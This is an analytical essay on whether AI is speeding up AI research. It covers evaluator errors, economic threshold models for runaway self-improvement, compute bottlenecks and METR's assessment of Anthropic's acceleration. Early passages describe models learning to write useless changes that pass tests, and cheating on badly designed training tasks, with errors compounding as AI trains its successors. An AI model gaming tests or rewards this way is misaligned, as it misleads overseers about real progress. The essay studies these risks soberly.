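Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes to a training program, of which 10 are real improvements. The evaluator accepts all 10, along with 20 of the 990 useless changes. A third of the accepted changes are real improvements, which a careful team can tolerate. The company then trains its next model to get more changes accepted. The new model is no better at finding improvements but much better at writing useless changes that pass, and the evaluator now accepts 100 of them. Accepted changes have risen from 30 to 110, while real improvements have stayed at 10.

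Nothing has improved, although research output appears to have risen 3.7-fold when judged by the score alone. To discover this, somebody has to check the accepted changes in another way, and there are now nearly four times as many to check.

METR's study is a milder, real example. The maintainers reviewed changes for 95 bugs, and their comments show what caused each rise in the test results.

| Model | Changes that passed the tests | What maintainers found, compared with the model above |
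|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more acceptable changes, but also more that failed to fix the bug properly |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly any more acceptable changes, but more whose only fault was poor code quality |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mostly better code quality |

Only part of the jump from 30 to 51 was real, because some of the additional passes were for code that did not work. METR did not investigate the cause, so this case shows that the score rose faster than quality, but not that anyone had trained the model to exploit the tests. The last row shows the opposite error, because the test result barely changed although the code improved in a way that maintainers cared about. GPT-5 passed 61 times, about as often as the two newest Claude models, but its code was substantially worse.

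In a feedback loop, errors like these can do more damage because later work builds on the accepted results. Training can also reinforce them. Clark notes that cheating is sometimes the best way to solve a badly designed training task, in which case the training teaches the model to cheat. He worries about small errors accumulating when AI systems train their successors. If a method of keeping models well behaved is 99.9 per cent accurate and each generation inherits the errors of the last, accuracy falls to about 95 per cent after 50 generations and about 61 per cent after 500. This assumes that nobody corrects the errors, so checking matters a great deal to the argument.

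AI companies can protect a test by keeping some of its data secret, as the builders of AIDE² did. Secrecy does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. In the weak-to-strong project, this problem appeared only when people tried the methods on larger models.

Models can help with some of this checking. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. The best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. Reproducing results this way would catch misreported numbers, but it could miss a bad measure in the original experiment because the reproduction would use the same one.

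### Is most AI research routine?

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote *When AI builds itself* for Anthropic, expect these gaps in judgement to matter less than one might think. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Ideas that transform the field, such as the transformer, arrive years apart.
2. In between, researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again.
3. Models are now very good at this kind of work.
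4. So models can drive most of the progress even if they never develop good research judgement.

In his own essay, Clark compares most AI research to building with Lego rather than discovering general relativity. Much of it consists of running variations on earlier experiments, and a program can choose which settings to vary. He expects relatively uncreative systems to be able to improve themselves, though more slowly than creative ones. He puts the chance that AI research will need no people by the end of 2028 at over 60 per cent.

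The NanoGPT speedrun gives this view some support, since most of its speedup came from shallow and moderate ideas. But a deep idea like Muon can be useful far beyond the contest, while a shallow change often helps only the program it was made for.

Clark gives neural architecture search as an example of a program that chose what to vary, but it supports his argument less well, because people had defined the set of designs it could choose from, and much of the judgement went into defining that set.

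Favaro and Clark consider the obvious reply that the choices left to people matter most. A team that picks the wrong problem gets nothing useful from solving it quickly. Anthropic's staff already have far more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so choosing among them has become harder. A comment on a post by Thomas Kwa of METR describes something similar in product development, where faster coding lets a team test more ideas, but the team finds good ones "about as often as before".

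Favaro and Clark answer that the gains would still compound, because people who spent nearly all their time setting directions, a small share of the work, could each steer much more research. This is plausible as a claim about speed, but Amdahl's law limits the gain. If setting directions takes 5 per cent of the original work and gets no faster, research can go at most 20 times as fast, unless the human share keeps shrinking.

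Their less cautious view is that it will shrink, because research judgement may be an ordinary capability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as they did the ability to explain jokes. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent in the next-step test and the growing share of work that Claude leads are some evidence for this. Neither measures how well models choose a research programme, and it can take years to find out whether such a choice was right. That delay also makes the skill hard to train or test.

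The value of judgement depends heavily on the cost of a failed attempt. Suppose one of 20 ideas will work. Someone with no judgement, who tries them in random order, needs 10.5 attempts on average. Someone who can narrow the list to four ideas that include the one that works needs 2.5. If an attempt costs $100, the better judge saves $800, and a company might as well let agents try everything. If an attempt is a training run that costs $1 million, the better judge saves $8 million. The cheaper experiments are, the stronger Favaro and Clark's argument is relative to their critics'.

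## Can limited compute or harder ideas stop the loop?

A model with perfect research judgement would still have to test its ideas, and tests take computing power. Each discovery may also make the next one harder to find. Economists have modelled both limits mathematically and derived a condition under which the loop would speed up by itself.

### Research without AI

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI research that people do unaided, it says:

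Ȧ = L^λ × A^φ

- A is algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the training compute, A doubles.
- Ȧ ("A-dot") is the rate at which A is rising, for example per year.
- L is research labour.
- λ (lambda) is the percentage by which Ȧ rises when labour rises by 1 per cent. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work.
- φ (phi) is the percentage by which Ȧ rises when A rises by 1 per cent. Earlier discoveries can provide tools for later ones, which raises φ, but they also use up the easy ideas, which lowers it.

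A has already risen a great deal. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700. Whether progress accelerates depends on the growth rate, Ȧ/A. Suppose A is 100 and rising by 10 a year, which is 10 per cent. This is the position once A reaches 200, with the same number of researchers:

| φ | Yearly rise in A | Growth rate |
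|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 14.1 | 7.1% |
| 1 | 20 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 28.3 | 14.1% |

Growth speeds up only if φ is above 1. In traditional industries φ is well below 1, which is consistent with their need for ever more research effort. Studies of software and AI algorithms also estimate that φ is below 1.

### Adding AI to the research staff

AI gives discoveries a second way to help. Better algorithms make a more capable model, which then helps to find better algorithms. Let C be the model's capability, and define two more elasticities:

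- q is the percentage by which C rises when A rises by 1 per cent.
- p is the percentage by which Ȧ rises when C rises by 1 per cent.

A 1 per cent rise in A now raises Ȧ by φ per cent directly and by another p × q per cent through the model. With human labour and compute fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

φ + p × q > 1.

Suppose φ is 0.5, q is 2 and p is 0.2. The total is 0.9, so growth slows even though AI is helping. If p rises to 0.3, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up. Growth can cross this threshold without a dramatic change in the model, because the threshold depends on the strength of the whole loop.

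Burtsev (2026) independently derives a similar threshold in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. Burtsev's "reproduction number" compares the extra research productivity an improvement brings with the rate at which research gets harder. When the number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. The number includes only gains that survive testing and reach the next model, so an evaluator that lets useless changes through lowers it.

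In the simplest version of this model, more staff or chips speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so a company can double its pace and be no closer to the threshold. Companies that learn from each other can cross the threshold together even if neither would alone. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and each gains 0.4 from the other's, their combined reproduction number is 1.1.

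### Fifteen per cent per point

To put numbers into their condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI researchers and experiment compute into a single quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes a product of three terms:

r × u × q > 1

The term r is the *return to research*, λ / (1 − φ), where λ now applies to all research effort, not just labour. This return equals the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The second term, u, is the gain in research effort from a more capable model.

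They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

- r is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year.
- q is about 6.5, the number of points that the index gains when training compute rises 2.7-fold. (The number 2.7 comes from natural logarithms.) They assume that better algorithms help as much as the equivalent amount of extra compute.
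- So u has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent more research effort for each index point.

The same reasoning works without logarithms:

1. Researchers triple algorithmic efficiency, which raises the index by about 7 points.
2. In the past, research effort had to triple for each further tripling of efficiency to take no longer than the last.
3. So the 7 points have to triple research effort. Otherwise the next tripling takes longer, unless the company adds people or chips.

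Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The loop would have passed the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. At that rate, tripling efficiency less than doubles research effort.

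Even the 9 per cent is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A fourfold gain in their own work also raises total research effort by less than fourfold, because experiments need compute as well.

But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. If the first 8 points had made research 1.3 times as productive and the last 8 had made it another 3.1 times as productive, the average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but the gain over the last 8 would be 15 per cent per point.

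### How much the result depends on the inputs

The return to research is also uncertain. The threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pre-training. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth for the whole process of building a model. Research effort may meanwhile be growing faster than threefold, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. Changing either input moves the threshold a long way:

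| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold (invented example) | 23% |

With tenfold growth, the estimated 9 per cent would already be above the threshold, so the calculation can't show that the loop is safely below it. Two of the people who made the calculation, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

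METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supplied new evidence in November 2026, but nobody appears to have published a recalculation since. Cunningham and colleagues had asked companies to publish how they divide their research spending, and Anthropic now reports how it allocates its compute, so some of the missing data may become available.

### Ten times the labour, the same chips

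A single figure for research effort hides a possible compute bottleneck. Once AI can do a researcher's work, a company can increase its research labour much faster than its supply of chips. How much the extra labour helps depends on how well it can replace experiment compute.

One common formula comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, as Kwa (2026) explains:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

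Both inputs are multiples of today's level. With ten times the labour and the same compute, progress is 10^0.55, or about 3.5 times as fast. (Labour here means the same researchers working faster. Ten times as many researchers would help less, because some would duplicate each other's work.)

An alternative is a formula with a fixed elasticity of substitution, σ, the measure of how easily one input can replace another. With equal weights on labour L and experiment compute K, and σ equal to ½, it becomes

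progress = 1 / (½ / L + ½ / K).

If L is 10 and K is 1, progress is 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times as fast. Even unlimited labour only removes the 0.05, so progress can at most double. This is Amdahl's law again, where experiments are the half of the work that doesn't speed up.

| Labour, with compute fixed | σ = ½, equal weights | Greenblatt's formula (σ = 1) | σ = 2, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
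| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 13 | 30 |
| No limit | 2 | No limit | No limit |

The formulas give nearly the same results when labour doubles but enormously different ones when it rises a hundredfold. Experience with modest amounts of AI help will therefore provide little evidence about which formula is right.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) leaves labour out of the Jones model and uses experiment compute as the only input, partly because this simplifies the calculations. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses Greenblatt's formula to argue that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's recent speedup.

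### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what σ means for runaway growth. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that chips stay fixed. More efficient algorithms then let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so labour rises with A. The condition for an explosion depends on σ, with λ again applying to all research effort:

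| Labour and experiment compute | Condition for an explosion | If φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each other easily (σ above 1) | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2, explosion |
| In between (σ = 1) | φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1 | 0.84, no explosion |
| Replace each other poorly (σ below 1) | φ > 1 | 0.4, no explosion |

The weight on compute, γ (gamma), is 0.45 in Greenblatt's formula. When σ is below 1, extra AI researchers eventually contribute almost nothing, so an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion too.

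One estimate of σ, which measures how easily compute and labour substitute for each other, uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company shifts strongly towards compute when it gets cheaper relative to wages, the two are good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58. Counting experiments close to the size of the best current models, instead of raw compute, gave −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace such experiments at all.

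The same records can support both answers. Suppose, for example, that wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and the best models become 100 times larger. A company responds by buying 100 times as much research compute per employee.

- Counted as compute, the input got ten times cheaper and the company bought 100 times as much of it. That is a very strong response, with a σ of 2.
- Counted as full-size experiments, the input got ten times more expensive, because each experiment needs 100 times the compute. The company still runs as many per employee as before. It hasn't replaced any of them with labour, so σ is 0.

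The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. The first estimate is more relevant if they can, and the second is more relevant if ideas have to work at nearly full size before anyone can trust them. Whitfill and Wu note one sign against the first estimate, which is that taking account of model size changed the result. That should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

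The data are too weak to settle the question. There are only 27 observations, many of the salaries are estimates, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Research compute is the roughest figure. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

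In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI company with the usual amount of compute but far fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much slower progress should also expect a company with a huge automated workforce to make much faster progress.

The second expectation doesn't necessarily follow from the first. In the formula with σ equal to ½, cutting labour to a tenth makes progress 5.5 times slower, while raising it tenfold makes progress only 1.8 times faster. Companies choose how many people and chips to buy, and one that avoids wasting either could well end up near the point where extra labour stops helping much. Without such choices, it would be a coincidence for today's companies to be there.

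### The case for an explosion

The calculation for Anthropic describes a loop that still includes many people. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers what happens once AI can do all of the research. According to Forethought's summary of the report, a company could soon run many more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers, which would speed up progress at once. Better software would then make the automated researchers more productive, while the remaining ideas got harder to find.

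The outcome depends on the return to research, r. In this setting, r is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If research effort rises in proportion to software and the first doubling takes 12 months, these are the times for the next two:

| r | Source of the figure | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Bottom of Eth and Davidson's range | 24 months | 48 months |
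| 0.8 | Efficiency of computer chess | 14.3 months | 17 months |
| 1.2 | Davidson and Houlden's best estimate | 10.7 months | 9.5 months |
| 1.4 | Efficiency of training for image recognition | 9.8 months | 8.1 months |
| 2 | Top of Eth and Davidson's range | 8.5 months | 6 months |

The figures come from Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a self-described rough research note. Both the best estimate and Eth and Davidson's range already make some allowance for limited experiment compute. Because the range spans 1, Forethought puts the chance that software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50 per cent.

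AI might also design better chips, and robots might build more of them. Forethought gives the chip design loop a 65 per cent chance and the chip production loop 80 per cent, both higher than the software loop, and gives all three together 90 per cent. These are personal judgements that leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

Such an acceleration need not be enormous. In a separate analysis, Forethought gives a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one, but only a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. Progress would also speed up even if r were below 1, according to Forethought's *Speed-up calculator*, because a much larger research workforce makes research faster whether or not the gains sustain themselves.

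Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add two effects to the loop. Better AI raises economic output, which pays for more research, and advances in one field help research in others. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere led within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite.

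Cunningham and colleagues' formulas give a rough idea of how much money could matter. In their wider model, compute bought with the proceeds of AI is part of the loop, not an outside input, and the strengths of the loops add up. At 9 per cent per index point, the research loop has a strength of about 0.56, so the financial loops would have to add 0.44 to bring the total to 1. Each index point would then need to raise spending on training compute by about 7 per cent, even if no extra money went to experiments or data.

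That looks hard for the whole economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. It looks easier for AI companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year, or grown about 8 per cent for each index point if better models caused all the growth. But investors pay for much of the expansion, and everyone's orders depend on the same chip factories. Local opposition can also limit growth. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

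### Obstacles and ways around them

Forethought argues that better algorithms can ease the shortage of experiments by reducing the compute each one needs, so the same chips can run more of them. That works if experiments can stay the same size. But better algorithms also make the best model more powerful for the same compute, and researchers may have to keep testing at its scale. Whitfill and Wu point out that the savings then cancel out, and a company that could run only three full-size tests before can still run only three.

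A company could get around limited compute by learning more from small tests. If a run with a thousandth of the compute reliably predicts the full-size result, the compute for three full-size tests is enough for 3,000 small ones. Better judgement about which small results to trust would therefore have much the same effect as extra compute.

Training time sets another limit. In Burtsev's model, the effects of an improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle, even with unlimited research effort. If that number is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, they grow by at most 44 per cent a year. With three-month cycles, they could double. But Forethought expects more efficient algorithms to shorten training runs, and improvements to a harness don't require training a new model.

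Limited compute could also slow the loop because some algorithms help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithmic efficiency in pre-training grew 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case, new algorithms would stop helping until the company had more training compute, so the loop would stall if its supply of chips were fixed. However, researchers may have found methods for large runs because their companies kept building larger computers. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do.

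Models also need data, and the researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. Companies may be able to gain from better filtering of web text only once. Practice environments are more promising because AI can help build them, but they work best for tasks with answers that a program can check. An acceleration could therefore stay narrow, with rapid progress in mathematics and code but much less in fields where results are hard to verify. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. A narrow system might still discover a better way of learning that helps in every field.

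Finally, the returns to research can fall as the loop runs. A kernel that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, however good the programmer is. The agents in the NanoGPT contest also ran out of improvements quickly, which Cunningham and colleagues take as a sign that buying more agent time currently adds little. More capable models may find improvements that the earlier ones missed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but one could still appear after that.

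### Cheap experiments and expensive ones

Eurisko and genetic programming could run thousands of experiments that each took little compute. Their problem was that p, the effect of a better product on the next discovery, was close to zero, because a better fleet or antenna does nothing for the next search. So p × q was also close to zero, and extra computing power could not change that.

For compilers p was somewhat larger, but still small, because a better compiler did little to help people invent new methods of translation.

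With language models, p is clearly above zero. A new model can help with nearly every part of the next round of research. But full-size experiments have become very expensive.

Work on harnesses is more like work on the earlier programming tools. Its experiments need little compute, but the ignition test of AIDE² gave no clear sign that one improvement helps produce the next. If AI companies get most of their quick gains from this kind of work, extra chips may not be enough to sustain those gains.

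## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Most of the evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research concerns Anthropic, which has published figures about its own work and let METR examine its internal data. It ranges from counts of code, which are easy to collect but hard to interpret, to an eleven-week outside assessment.

### Counting code and asking staff

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Output had stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself, and climbed faster in 2026, when Claude started working alone for longer.

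Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a study of GitHub developers by Demirer and colleagues, AI tools raised lines of code 17-fold but releases only 1.3-fold.

Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic had presumably not considered the errors worth four years of anyone's time, so counting the fixes as four years of valuable work would be wrong.

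In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa nevertheless argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure implies that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.

The intuition is that people would not merge eight times as much code if the extra code were useless. A simple formula for a researcher's output is

output = code^a × other work^(1 − a),

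where a is the share of time that the researcher spent on coding before AI. In this formula, people go on spending the same share of their time on coding however fast it gets. Eight times as much code therefore means that coding has become eight times as fast, and total output rises by a factor of 8^a.

| Share of time spent on coding before AI | Gain in total output |
|---|---|
| 9% | 1.2 times |
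| 25% | 1.7 times |
| One third | 2 times |
| Half | 2.8 times |
| 61% | 3.6 times |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes from the review of developers' time that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. The gain exceeds two only for people who used to spend more than a third of their time coding, and it is smaller if the extra code is less useful than the old code.

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

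Such surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier one, which Anthropic had used to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR objected to its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

People may also mean different things by "four times". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a strict definition, under which Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI and instead have technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. Someone who codes ten times as fast but attends the same meetings could sincerely answer "four" without meeting this standard.

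### When feeling faster was wrong

METR's 2025 randomised trial showed how wrong such impressions can be. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent, but the tasks had taken 19 per cent longer with AI.

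For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they thought they had taken 80 minutes with it, but they had actually taken 119. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor, their fourfold gain would really be 2.7-fold, though there is no particular reason to expect the same error from different people using much better models.

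The trial's tools date from early 2025, so it is now mainly useful as a warning about self-reports. METR later ran a follow-up with newer tools, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions the new data. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4 per cent less, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

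Both results are consistent with no effect, but the follow-up probably underestimated the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without it. AI presumably helps a lot with those tasks. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but that the data were too weak to show how much.

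Even a perfect trial of this kind would show only how quickly people finish tasks, not whether the company's next model arrives sooner or is better.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of November 2026 comes much closer to answering that question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had a team at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

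METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which allowed METR to include models that the company never released. This is also the date that matters for the feedback loop, because a model can help with research as soon as researchers have it.

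| Analysis of AECI scores | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes partly from assumptions about how hard the tasks are. If the last few questions on a benchmark are far harder than the rest, going from 80 to 90 per cent takes a bigger improvement in ability than going from 40 to 50. The same results can imply different rates of progress under different assumptions, and most of the assumptions METR tried fit the data about equally well.

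METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about how much of the speedup comes from AI, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI still could not independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

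Outsiders cannot check much of this, because METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other companies speed up. The table above therefore shows why a twofold pace is plausible, but not why METR settled on it.

METR disclosed some reasons for caution. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also depends on companies for future access. But the result does not look like wishful thinking, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

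The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. In August the company said publicly that it had not reached that factor. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the estimate just below two, with a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The benchmark data can't distinguish 1.97 from 2, because the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

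### A jump or a lasting change?

A single unusually good model can look like acceleration. Suppose a company's models gain 15 index points a year. The company then releases a much larger model that adds 10 points at once, and progress returns to the old rate. Including that jump, its models gain 25 points over the following year, 1.7 times the usual amount, although the pace of research has not changed.

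Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new family of models, could have caused such a jump. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone fit this explanation, but the unreleased ones do not, because they continue the steeper trend. Including the unreleased models raised an earlier estimate of the speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

There may also have been both a jump and a lasting acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fits quite well. The lasting acceleration is smaller in this version.

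Another possible explanation is that the change is lasting but AI didn't cause it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Companies train these models with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Coding agents were too weak at the time to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later.

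This objection is compatible with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about why progress is still fast a year later, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. Future models should help settle this. OpenAI's pace stayed roughly constant after its doubling. If Anthropic's does too, the training method becomes a more likely explanation. A further speedup would need some other cause, and AI would be an obvious candidate.

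### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have helped individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

1. **Researchers provide only part of the progress.** Models improve because of better algorithms and because of more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to supply the whole increase. Suppose each used to contribute two units of progress a year, four in total. To reach eight units, algorithms have to contribute six, which is three times as many as before. Cotra puts the necessary factor at 2.5 to 3 and widens it to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
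2. **Labour is only one input to better algorithms.** Researchers also need compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute grows no faster than before, progress rises with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold speedup then takes four to nine times the labour.
3. **Ideas run out faster.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months at that pace, Cotra estimates, the uplift has to be about tenfold.

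By a tenfold uplift, Cotra means that researchers get as much done as if they experienced ten days for every day that passes outside.

The squaring in the second step makes the answer very sensitive to the pace. This table uses the same assumptions as the example in the first step, and leaves out the third step:

| Overall pace of progress | Pace of progress in algorithms | Labour uplift needed |
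|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR would not have been surprised by a pace of 1.3 or 3, so its assessment is compatible with an uplift of about 3-fold to 25-fold. The table also attributes the whole speedup to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI's part of METR's estimate is a factor of about 1.7, which the same method converts to a 5.8-fold uplift.

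Cotra notes that tenfold is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff reported in October, which was that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. But that figure is an average from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The calculation could also easily have produced 3 or 25, so its closeness to 12 is little evidence that it is right.

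The inference also depends on extra labour making up for limited experiments. If labour and compute replace each other as poorly as in the pessimistic formula, with an elasticity of substitution of one half, even unlimited labour can only double the pace of algorithmic progress. Tripling the pace would then also require more compute for experiments.

### Who gets the credit for extra chips

Tadepalli thinks Anthropic probably used more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute for testing ideas is a separate input. A company whose researchers can suddenly try many more ideas has a strong reason to buy chips to test them. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more.

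Suppose AI makes researchers three times as productive and the company responds by tripling its research compute. In Greenblatt's formula, labour then multiplies progress by 3^0.55 and compute by 3^0.45, which together triple it. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain and compute for 45 per cent. If METR's 80 per cent figure for AI covers both, AI labour's share is 55 per cent of 80, or 44 per cent, which is less than half.

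The same change greatly reduces Cotra's estimate. If compute grows in proportion to labour, a threefold speedup in algorithms requires three times the labour instead of nine.

Tadepalli infers how much compute Anthropic should have bought and does not measure how much it did buy. Chips may have been scarce, or Anthropic may have needed them to serve customers and train its next model. In either case, it would have increased its research compute by less than Tadepalli infers, and AI's share would be higher.

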